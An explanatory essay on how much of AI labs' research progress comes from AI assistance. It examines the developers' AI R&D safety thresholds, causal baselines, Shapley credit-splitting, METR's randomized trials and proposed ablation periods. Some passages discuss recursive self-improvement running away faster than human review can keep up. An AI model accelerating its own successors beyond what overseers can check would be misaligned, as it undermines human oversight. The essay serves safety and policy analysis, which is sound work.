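# How much of AI developers' research progress is due to AI assistance?

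## Why does it matter whether AI caused the progress?

AI developers are companies that build large AI models. The leading ones, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now use their own models to help build the next ones. Staff give the models code to write, experiments to watch and results to sort. AI assistance means any such use, from a tool that finishes a line of code to agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that run experiments by themselves. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on the subject with company researchers, officials and forecasters. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes the practice as already widespread at the time, and notes that researchers often start using a new model before the public can.

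The companies credit AI assistance with a good deal of their progress. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping scientists to build their successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported OpenAI's figure that agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. An outsider can't work out the counterfactual from either statement, which is how much slower these companies would have progressed without AI assistance. A "major factor" could be a fifth of the progress or most of it, and the agents may be doing some work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do.

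### What goes into AI research

Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. The researcher first chooses that question over many others, then designs a test, perhaps by training two small models that differ only in their data. Next, someone writes and debugs the code and collects or generates the data. Running the experiment can be as simple as starting a program, but a large one requires spreading the work over many machines and watching for failures. Finally, the researcher analyzes the results, which usually suggests the next question. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same cycle but counts coding as part of the design.

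AI helps more with some of these stages than others. Toner and colleagues distinguish research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas get computing power, from research engineers, who write code, fix bugs and keep experiments from crashing. The clearest gains in 2025 were in engineering. One accomplished researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Another participant, who worked at a leading developer, was using internal tools to produce around a thousand new practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. The evidence that AI helps with scientists' tasks is thinner. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts.

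All of this work requires more than labor. Researchers need experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas, and the developer needs training compute, the computing power used for a model's final training. The developer also gets ideas from outside, through published papers, openly available models and new hires. AI tools are the newest of these inputs.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a simple account in which a model's capability depends on its "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by software progress. Software progress is the improvement from better algorithms, data and methods at a fixed amount of training compute. It requires both researchers and compute for experiments, since ideas are worth little without the chips to test them. AI assistance mostly adds to research labor, which affects the finished model through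 software progress.

The main difficulty is that all of these inputs have been growing together. In the same twelve months, a leading developer may hire many more people, open new data centers, adopt ideas its rivals have published and give its staff a much better model. If its pace of progress (how much its models improve per unit of time on a stated measure) then rises, any of those changes could be a cause. Acceleration is the current pace divided by an earlier pace, so 2x means progress is twice as fast, whatever caused the increase.

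Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, gives an example in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in an ordinary year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling that pace means fitting two such years into one, for 81-fold growth (9 × 9). The developer could do this by spending more to raise training compute 27-fold while algorithms still improve 3-fold. Alternatively, training compute could still triple while algorithms improve 27-fold, as much as they used to in three years. Even this second route need not involve AI, because extra experiment compute, a wave of hiring or a good idea from elsewhere also speeds up software progress. The curve of capability over time would look the same in every case.

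AI assistance could be contributing a lot to research even in a year when the pace of progress does not change. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a developer needs growing inputs just to maintain its pace. AI assistance could be making up for harder problems or slower hiring.

### The feedback loop

To a customer who only wants a better model, the cause is of no interest. It matters for what happens next.

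A developer can double its research pace by expanding its computing power faster. To stay at that pace, it has to keep expanding at the faster rate, and it eventually runs short of money, chips or electricity. If the doubling comes from AI assistance instead, the faster research produces a better model sooner, that model takes over more of the research, and the next model arrives sooner still. The mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme form of this loop in 1964 and called it an "intelligence explosion".

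There are decent reasons to doubt that the loop would run away. Chan and colleagues list two things that could slow it: automated researchers still need compute for their experiments, and new tools take effort to fit into existing work. Cotra adds a third, diminishing returns. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researcher uplift (how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to achieve what they achieve with it) has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. The loop speeds up only if each better model speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty slows it down. Participants in the 2025 workshop tended to fall into two camps, one expecting rapid progress toward a high degree of automation and the other an early plateau. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not resolve this disagreement, because the camps start from different assumptions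 about how AI research works. Participants still broadly agreed that explosive scenarios are possible and justify preparation now.

Such scenarios are worrying because people understand and check less of the research as AI does more of it, and because everyone has less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond as the research speeds up. Much of this could happen without outsiders knowing, since companies use their strongest models internally before anyone else sees them. Developers need to know how much of the progress AI caused to judge whether human review is keeping up with what their models produce. Governments need to know to decide what companies should report and at what level of automation stricter rules should start. Forecasters have the most direct need, because their predictions depend on what caused the acceleration. Cotra argues that if AI-driven acceleration compounds,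 a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The same acceleration would not support that extrapolation if it came from a large purchase of chips.

### The developers' own thresholds

The safety rules of three leading developers call for stronger precautions once a model reaches a certain level of capability in AI research. The three developers treat the cause of research progress quite differently.

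Anthropic's wording is the most explicit. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, the company crosses the threshold if its models could substitute for all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if there is "dramatic acceleration", which requires two conditions to hold together.

- Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. It compares this with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research, and also with the fastest rate it has actually seen without them over at least three model generations.
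- It is plausible that the doubling is substantially attributable to the automation of research or engineering, and not to headcount, compute or general productivity, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The second condition, the causal clause, doesn't require proof, because "plausible" is a low bar for evidence. The word "substantially" leaves the required share open, so someone who put AI's share at a third and someone who put it at four-fifths could both claim to be applying the clause correctly.

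If Anthropic judges that it has reached this level of capability, it plans to adopt far stronger security, keep complete logs of its critical development work and have at least one outside expert party review its risk reports. If it also has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it has committed to delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra reads an outside investigation as showing that it already has.

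Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model it gave to a limited set of partners that April, explains the reason for the clause. Anthropic sees the feedback loop as the danger and wants to catch it, preferably in its early stages. Headcount, tooling and compute all affect a lab's overall pace, so a hiring spree or a new data center could trigger a threshold based on pace alone. Anthropic therefore wants to count AI-attributable acceleration, the part of an acceleration that would be absent without AI assistance. Mythos Preview's gains were above the earlier trend, and Anthropic attributed them to factors other than AI-accelerated research. But its main reason for concluding that the model had not crossed the threshold was that, in extensive daily use, Mythos Preview did not seem close to being able to substitute for the company's research scientists and engineers.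 Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion about the threshold than it had been for any earlier model.

In the same document Anthropic argued that the overall pace of progress is still a useful first check, because if progress is not accelerating, the company can be reasonably sure that AI is not accelerating it. This works only if nothing else is slowing the company down. By July Anthropic had considered the case in which overall progress is steady or slowing but would be dramatically slower without advanced AI tools. It decided that this case would not meet the threshold, reasoning that if other factors keep offsetting the speedup from AI, the same trend will probably continue and not become a takeoff. That seems sensible for a threshold meant to detect a takeoff, but it means that the threshold does not measure AI's contribution, since a developer could owe most of its progress to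 AI and remain below it. Anthropic concedes in the policy's change log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026) sets "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities through which a model could lead to severe harm. The levels for machine-learning research are meant to show when such abilities might weaken society's capacity to manage AI risks in general. For most dangers, Google DeepMind has to assume that outsiders may try harder than its testers to draw a capability out of a model. For AI research, it does not expect any other group to put in significantly more effort than it does, so it may use information about its own success in accelerating research as evidence, alongside formal tests. That evidence depends on a causal claim that AI accelerated the research, but the provision does not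 explain how the company would separate AI's share of a speed-up from that of new chips or new staff. Once a model reaches one of these research levels, Google DeepMind normally requires adequate security for its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) even for further development, and extra safeguards on its use before outside release or high-risk internal use.

OpenAI set its thresholds in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). The company was revising the framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It still applied the framework on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the top level for cybersecurity. The framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a highly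 capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to what those researchers had in 2024. This is a causal test of how much a model helps individual researchers, and it sets no requirement for the company's overall pace. A lab whose engineers all had such an assistant might still spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish.

OpenAI gives two signs of the "Critical" level, which means fully automated AI research. The first is a superhuman research-scientist agent, which would be enough even without evidence that progress had sped up. The second is a model "causing" a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation every four weeks. At the "Critical" level, the company must halt further development until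 it has specified adequate safeguards. Yet OpenAI includes no counterpart to Anthropic's list of other factors to exclude, so only the word "causing" rules them out. This omission matters more over time because the comparison is always with 2024, and the chips bought and researchers hired since then also shorten the interval between generations.

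## Progress without AI, compared with what?

OpenAI measures its models' help against what its researchers had in 2024, while Anthropic measures its pace against the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions. The two tests could give different answers for the same lab in the same month without either being wrong. "Due to AI" has a definite meaning only once someone picks a baseline, the alternative to compare actual progress with.

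Statisticians make this comparison precise with the idea of potential outcomes. In a given year, a lab has a pace of progress with AI assistance and a pace without it, and the effect of AI is the difference between the two. Only one of them happens, so any estimate of AI's contribution compares a pace that someone measured with a pace that someone had to infer.

A lab's pace before the AI tools arrived is an obvious estimate of its current pace without AI, but the pace without AI may have changed since then. By Cotra's argument about easy ideas running out, a lab that lost its AI today might well fall below its old pace. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a change in the other direction, with part of the recent speed-up coming from progress getting easier, for instance through reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at a task). Suppose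 a lab's pace was 1 before the tools arrived and is 2 now. If its pace today without AI would be 0.8, AI adds 1.2, which is more than the whole increase. If it would be 1.3, AI adds 0.7, which is less than the whole increase.

### Four baselines

The broadest comparison is with having no AI tools at all. It shows how much the research depends on AI altogether, and it tends to give a high estimate because it counts every tool, from the newest agents to years-old code completion. Researcher uplift uses this baseline. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, calls this uplift "serial labor acceleration". It defines the uplift as the number X at which a company would be indifferent between keeping its present situation and having staff who do everything X times faster, including meetings and thinking, but without AI assistance.

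Even a "no AI" comparison has to specify which uses of AI it excludes. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on synthetic data generated by other models, according to the model's system card. If "no AI" excludes such data, the lab loses training data as well as its researchers' AI tools, and the estimate of AI's contribution goes up. One option is to set a cut-off date, and Redwood Research's definition includes the alternative "or only 2020 AIs". Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023, but in a different part of its policy, which covers whether a model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons.

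Comparing today's AI tools with last year's gives a smaller number than comparing them with no AI, since last year's tools already did part of the work. This comparison shows how much the latest tools added, which forecasters need to know to judge whether the feedback loop is getting stronger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked engineers and researchers how AI changed the value of their work. In the results that METR (2026) published in May, they estimated that, compared with having no AI, their work was about 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and about 2 times as valuable in March 2026. Dividing 2 by 1.3 shows that the value rose by roughly half compared with using the previous year's tools. METR has doubts about the size of these estimates. Its own staff gave the lowest ones of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people misjudge how much AI helps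 them.

The age of the tools also affects which model deserves credit, because researchers build a new model with the help of older ones. Anthropic argued in the Mythos Preview system card that even if AI had caused the recent bend in its capability trend, Mythos Preview would not be the model responsible. Redwood Research thought this should be the opposite of reassuring, because if weaker models had already produced a large acceleration, a stronger one should produce a larger one. Anthropic's argument seems right to me only about past progress, while a safety threshold is mostly about future progress.

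The estimate also depends on how the lab came to be without AI. Suppose someone removed the tools overnight from a lab that had built its work around them. Engineers would be left with code that no person had read closely, and managers would have too few people for the work they had planned. This baseline is useful for estimating how far an outage or a sudden ban would set a lab back. It gives a high estimate at first, but part of the loss is disruption that would fade as people adjusted. Software developers have already adapted to working with AI to some extent. In February, METR (2026) reported a significant increase in developers who declined to join an experiment because they did not wish to work without AI.

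Asking how long last week's work would have taken by hand can overstate the overnight loss. Redwood Research calls this measure "current work acceleration". Suppose an engineer spends a 40-hour week using AI to build a training tool that would have taken 60 hours by hand and a dashboard that would have taken 100. Doing both by hand would take 160 hours, which suggests a speed-up of 4x. But without AI, the engineer would never have built the dashboard. If the dashboard was worth very little, the useful speed-up was closer to 60 divided by 40, or 1.5x.

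Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, reports that colleagues there generate a lot of code they wouldn't write by hand, for example to chart all the dependencies between a project's tasks or to redo all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Kwa calls such work "Cadillac tasks", a term from the economist Tom Cunningham. A reader commenting on the Redwood Research essay objects more generally that comparing the same work with and without AI ignores how AI changes what work a company does.

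The remaining baseline is a lab that never adopted the tools. It would have hired more engineers, built more conventional software and organized its teams differently, and it could have run experiments on the chips that now run its agents. This comparison counts only the benefits of AI that the lab could not have obtained another way. The substitutes usually make the estimate lower than in the overnight case, by an amount that depends on how well extra people can replace faster ones. Redwood Research defines a separate measure for this, "parallel labor acceleration", which is how many times larger the company would have to be, without AI, to do equally well. It considers multiplying staff much less useful than multiplying speed by the same factor, since people have to coordinate and many research steps must happen in sequence. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have matched Anthropic's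 recent speed-up. If that is right, the option of hiring lowers the estimate only a little.

Past AI assistance raises the never-adopted estimate. A lab that loses its tools overnight keeps the code, data and discoveries that AI has already helped produce, while a lab that never had the tools lacks those too. The difference grows with every year of use.

### Dividing credit when inputs multiply

Even after choosing a baseline for AI, we need a way to divide credit between AI and everything else that changed. Suppose a lab starts at a pace of 1. AI assistance alone would double the pace, and extra compute alone would raise it to 1.5. Together they would triple it, because their effects multiply (2 × 1.5 = 3). We then have to decide how much of the total gain of 2 to credit to AI.

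If AI arrives first, it raises the pace from 1 to 2, which is 50% of the total gain of 2. If the compute arrives first, AI raises the pace from 1.5 to 3, which is 75% of the total gain. The same tools add more in the second case because the lab is already faster when they arrive.

| How to assign the credit | AI | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| Add AI first, then compute | 50% | 50% |
| Add compute first, then AI | 75% | 25% |
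| Average the two orders (Shapley value) | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Split on a logarithmic scale | 63% | 37% |

AI alone adds 1 to the pace and compute alone adds 0.5, but together they add 2, so 0.5 of the gain appears only when the lab has both. Without the AI tools, the pace would fall from 3 to 1.5, so the team in charge of them could truthfully claim 75% of the gain. Without the new chips, the pace would fall from 3 to 2, so the data center team could truthfully claim 50%. These shares add up to 125% because both include the 0.5 that requires AI and compute together.

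To find how much of the acceleration is due to AI with everything else left as it is, the right calculation adds AI last, which gives 75%. The choice of order becomes a problem when someone wants shares for all the inputs that sum to 100%.

A logarithmic split gives the same answer in either order because it treats each effect as a multiplier. If AI alone doubles the pace of research, compute alone multiplies it by 1.5, and the two together triple it, AI's share is log 2 divided by log 3, or 63%. This works neatly only if the effects multiply. If AI and compute together had raised the pace to 2.5 times the original instead of 3, their separate logarithms would add up to more than the total, and someone would again have to decide which input's share to reduce.

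The Shapley value also handles that case. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a group of players who achieve more together than apart. An input's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across every possible order in which the inputs could arrive. For AI in the example, that is the average of 1 and 1.5, which is 1.25 out of 2. The shares always sum to the whole, an input that never adds anything gets nothing, and two inputs with identical effects get equal credit. Shapley proved that no other rule has all these properties and also meets one further condition about combining separate problems.

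The Shapley and logarithmic figures in the table happen to be close because of the particular numbers used. If AI alone gave 10x, compute alone gave 2x, and the two together gave 20x, AI's share would be 71% by the Shapley value and 77% on a logarithmic scale. It would be 47% if AI were added first and 95% if it were added last.

The Shapley value is a convention for sharing credit, and someone still has to choose the baseline and decide what counts as a separate input. The second choice can change AI's share even when nothing in the lab changes. If AI, experiment compute and training compute each double the pace of research, for 8x in all, each gets a third of the credit. If an analyst instead treats the two kinds of compute as one input, AI's share rises to 36%.

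The calculation also needs the pace of research under every combination of inputs. Two inputs have four combinations and ten have 1,024, but a real lab can be observed only under the combinations it actually used. The result doesn't predict what would happen if the lab lost its AI. In the original example, the Shapley value attributes 1.25 of the gain to AI, but removing the tools would lower the pace by 1.5.

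### Share of the acceleration and share of the progress

People can also confuse AI's share of an increase in pace with its share of total progress. Suppose a lab's pace doubled from 1 to 2, and AI caused 80% of the increase. AI then accounts for 0.8 of the current pace of 2, or 40% of current progress. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes the lab about 1.67 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). A headline about this same lab could use the 80%, the 40% or the 1.67.

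The 80% is close to a real estimate. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), an outside investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI. That is a share of the acceleration, but it could easily be misread as the share of Anthropic's research that AI does.

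AI's share of current progress is its share of the acceleration multiplied by the increase in pace and divided by the current pace, so it depends heavily on the size of the acceleration. For example, if AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its share of current progress is 27% if the pace rose 1.5-fold and 53% if it tripled.

This conversion counts only AI's contribution to the acceleration, so it assumes that AI contributed nothing to the earlier pace. That is unlikely for recent comparisons. METR's earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and developers' staff were already using AI tools by then. If AI was responsible for a tenth of the earlier pace and that contribution continued, its part of the current pace would be 0.9 instead of 0.8, and its share of progress would be 45% instead of 40%.

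AI's share of progress also depends on the period measured. Lorica notes METR's view that factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025, so a share estimated for the autumn of 2026 doesn't apply to the whole preceding year. Suppose a lab progressed at a pace of 1 unit per year for six months and 2 units per year for the next six, with AI causing 80% of the increase throughout. The lab made 1.5 units of progress over the year (0.5 + 1), of which AI contributed 0.4 (80% of the extra 0.5). AI therefore accounts for 27% of the year's progress but 40% of the pace at the end of it.

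### Direct and indirect effects

The examples so far have treated AI and compute as separate causes, but AI assistance can also affect how much compute a lab has. AI assistance has a direct effect when it speeds up research with the lab's chips, staff and money held fixed. It has an indirect effect when it changes those inputs and the change speeds up research.

Revenue is the most visible route, because more AI revenue means more money for compute, as Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* By Todd's count, the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing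 by 4x per year*.

Only some of the chips that AI sales pay for can be credited to AI assistance, even indirectly. A company that sold AI models to millions of customers but forbade its own researchers to use them would still have revenue to spend on chips. The indirect effect of assistance is the extra revenue a company earns because AI helped it build better models, or build them sooner. Crediting all those chips to "AI" changes the question from AI's effect as a research tool to its effect as a business.

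AI can also lead a lab to buy more compute, because faster researchers have more ideas to test, which makes extra experiment compute a better investment. In the earlier example, AI doubles the lab's pace and extra compute raises it by half, so together they raise it from 1 to 3. If the lab bought the new chips only because AI had sped up its researchers, then without AI it would not have bought them and the pace would have stayed at 1. AI's total effect is then the entire gain of 2. Its direct effect, measured with compute held fixed, is 1 with the old chips or 1.5 with the new ones.

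The choice of comparison can change the answer for a real company. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research compute in proportion to the uplift from AI, and that accounting for this expansion cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's figure of 80% to under half. The added compute would instead count as part of AI's effect if Anthropic were compared with a lab that never adopted AI and so never had that incentive to expand.

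The better choice depends on the decision it will inform. A government considering limits on research compute needs to know how much the chips contribute, regardless of why the company bought them. The reason for the purchase matters to a forecaster studying the feedback loop, because compute that follows from AI assistance can keep growing as the assistance improves. The causal clause in Anthropic's threshold doesn't specify how to count compute that the company bought because automation had made it more useful.

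## What happens when AI is withheld from tasks or for a period?

The most direct way to measure what AI adds is to withhold it and see how much slower the work goes. Experimenters have done this for single tasks, where they can randomly allow or forbid AI hundreds of times. Withholding AI from a whole team for weeks would better show how much a developer's progress depends on it, but would disrupt far more work.

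### A coin flip for each task

People give AI the jobs it is good at, so comparing the tasks they did with AI to the ones they did by hand would be misleading. If researchers instead choose at random which tasks get AI, the two groups should be about equally hard on average, and a difference in time too large to be luck must come from the AI.

METR ran a trial of this type between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had each worked for about five years on a large open-source project (software whose code anyone can read and improve). The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.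 After the forecasts were made, the researchers randomly assigned each job to be done with AI either allowed or forbidden.

On AI-allowed tasks, the programmers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of the time. On AI-forbidden tasks, they could not use generative AI, but they could still use search engines. They reported their hours, usually recorded their screens and earned $150 an hour. The trial's 246 tasks took two hours on average.

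Defining the tasks before they are randomly assigned matters because AI can inflate the usual measures of output. In this trial, programmers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour a task was forecast to take when they could use AI, so counting lines would have shown a large gain.

The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists forecasting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. The programmers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer (their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times), but they were wrong about the direction of AI's effect. Their mistake is a good reason to be wary of surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up.

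The 19% is an adjusted figure. The raw averages differed by 34%, but random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI-allowed group, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the programmers' forecasts. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the trial is much better evidence against a large speedup than for a slowdown of any particular size.

AI may have slowed the programmers down partly because they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and the programmers' overconfidence in AI. They warned that people working on small new projects or in unfamiliar code could see a substantial speedup. AI labs do a lot of both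 kinds of work, so the slowdown was weak evidence about AI research even in 2025, and the tools have changed greatly since then.

### When programmers refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with the same random assignment and newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, 10 of whom had been in the first trial. METR (2026) published the raw results in February but warned against relying on them. The last column of the table converts time into speed, so a task that takes 18% less time counts as 1.22x speed.

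| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 programmers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| 10 of the same programmers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| 47 new programmers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both later intervals include zero. Taken at face value, the results would mean AI gave these programmers a modest speedup or none. METR's main objection is that the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helps most.

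More and more programmers said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour and on tasks they chose themselves. People who expect the most from AI have the strongest reason to stay out of the study. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR they had left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

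A trial that withholds AI can miss much of its effect if programmers leave out the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand but only 2 with AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, so AI makes the programmer 1.9 times as fast. If the programmer leaves out the tenth task, the remaining nine take 18 hours either way, and the trial shows no effect.

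METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who lose a lot by working without AI might do it for $150 but not for $50, so the cut probably drove more of them away and lowered the estimate further. It also makes the two trials harder to compare, because both the pay and the tools changed. METR thinks rising expectations of AI were the bigger cause of the refusals.

The timing problem, by contrast, could bias the result in either direction. Programmers who use several agents at once often work on something else while an agent finishes. Suppose two tasks would each take an hour by hand, and a programmer with two agents completes both in 70 minutes by switching between them. Recording 70 minutes for each task makes AI appear to slow the programmer down, though the programmer did two hours' work in 70 minutes. Recording only the time spent typing instructions, and not the time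 spent checking the results, makes AI look more helpful than it is.

Some programmers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the remaining no-AI tasks were unrepresentatively easy, and the comparison understates AI's benefit. Others said that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for instance in how many tests they wrote. That could bias the time comparison for or against AI, depending on which condition produced better work. Programmers also told METR that they now attempt different types of tasks that suit agents. Some of these may be "Cadillac tasks", on which the time saved overstates the value gained.

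METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound. It believes AI was speeding up these programmers by early 2026, but it treats the data as very weak evidence of how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable". The refusals affected only a minority of programmers and tasks, which limits the bias, but that minority includes the heaviest users of AI, who probably most resemble an AI lab's staff. The median respondent to METR's survey that spring reported working 3 times as fast with AI, far above any speedup in the table. Selection probably lowers the trial's figure, and the survey's figure is inflated if people still overestimate how much AI speeds them up, as they did in 2025.

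METR is considering several changes to its study design, including shorter, more intensive trials with better pay, and assigning tasks instead of letting participants choose them. It could also randomize people instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Participants could then no longer withhold individual tasks, but some would have to work without AI entirely, which gives enthusiasts even more reason to refuse to take part. An AI company has an advantage here because it can make such a trial part of its employees' jobs.

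Even with perfect compliance, a task-by-task trial doesn't change how the rest of the lab works. A person working without AI still builds on code that colleagues wrote with it and follows plans that managers made assuming everyone has it.

### Withholding AI from a whole team

An ablation period is a period when a developer withholds AI assistance to see what changes. It can capture effects that tests on single tasks miss, such as agents monitoring experiments overnight, or one person's slow work holding up everyone else's.

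The developer would first have to choose a baseline. Replacing the newest model with last year's would disrupt research much less than removing every AI tool, and staff would be more likely to put up with it.

The period without AI has to be long enough for researchers to complete some experiments after the first weeks, which would mostly show them struggling with unfamiliar routines. Six weeks, with the first two left out of the analysis, is probably close to the minimum even for a team whose experiments take only days.

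The developer should choose at random when each team works without AI, because managers would otherwise pick a quiet month. It could divide the year into six-week blocks and draw lots for which blocks each team spends without AI. It would announce each draw at short notice, so that teams could not rush through their AI agent work beforehand. Each team should also keep the same share of experiment compute throughout, so that the effect of a change in compute isn't mistaken for the effect of AI.

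The team would have to choose its measure of success before the draw. Counts of code or experiments are poor measures because AI inflates them. A better measure is software progress, which the developer could assess by how much less training compute a team's new methods need to reach a given score. The developer could have this judged by people who do not know which block the methods came from.

Smaller effects take more blocks to detect. Suppose a team's output normally varies by about 30% from block to block. With n blocks of each type, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 30% × √(2/n), and an effect must be about twice that to be distinguishable from chance. If AI doubles the team's output, withholding it cuts output by 50%, and three blocks of each type are just enough. If AI makes the team only 1.2 times as productive, withholding it cuts output by 17%, and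 about 26 blocks of each type are needed. That would take one team six years, or twelve teams about six months.

A lab where AI matters a great deal could measure AI's contribution fairly quickly by withholding it, but would also lose the most progress by doing so. If AI doubles output, a team loses three weeks of progress for every six weeks it works without AI. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called a six-week delay to a single model "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Testing one team at a time would limit the lab's losses.

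Rusty skills would also distort the result. A researcher who has written little code by hand for a year is slower without AI than one who never stopped, and two weeks of practice may not restore their speed. One programmer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use AI, reports that several teams that used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. If OpenAI withdrew the agents for six weeks, its researchers would also lack the human help that the agents had replaced. The resulting slowdown would therefore overstate AI's contribution, because a lab that had never adopted the tools would still have that help.

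Postponed work further exaggerates AI's effect. Suppose a team can produce 10 units of work in a block with AI and 8 in a block without it. If the team postpones 2 units of work suited to agents until AI is available again, and the agents can handle the extra work, its measured output is 6 units without AI and 12 with it. AI then appears to double the team's output, when the true increase is a quarter. The same behavior spoiled METR's second trial, and an employer can't prevent this form of it just by making participation compulsory.

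Slow results have the opposite effect, shrinking the measured difference between blocks with and without AI. An experiment that finishes during a block without AI may test an idea that an agent helped develop months earlier, and an improvement found in June may not reach a finished model until winter. Some results of AI-assisted work are therefore counted in the block without AI, while the next block with AI starts with fewer promising ideas. Help from other teams that still have AI shrinks the difference further. Withholding AI from the whole lab would prevent this but leave no other team to compare with in the same weeks. Giving a new tool to some teams before others would be less disruptive, though teams with the tool would still help those without it.

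The developers' public evidence about AI assistance comes from methods other than withholding it. OpenAI's account relies on usage records, experiment counts and agents' task success rates, and includes no period without AI. Lorica's list of what METR examined at Anthropic doesn't include one either. It covers performance data, training compute, staffing figures, employee surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so it could have run such an experiment without the public knowing. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied on a staff survey, which METR (2026) judged to be little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic framed it.

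### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to improve future models. The wait resembles a small ablation period, but Constantin reports that Amodei called it an experiment, meaning a policy experiment, and said it may grow longer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) says the purpose is to slow the process by which models help to build their successors, and Amodei has recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

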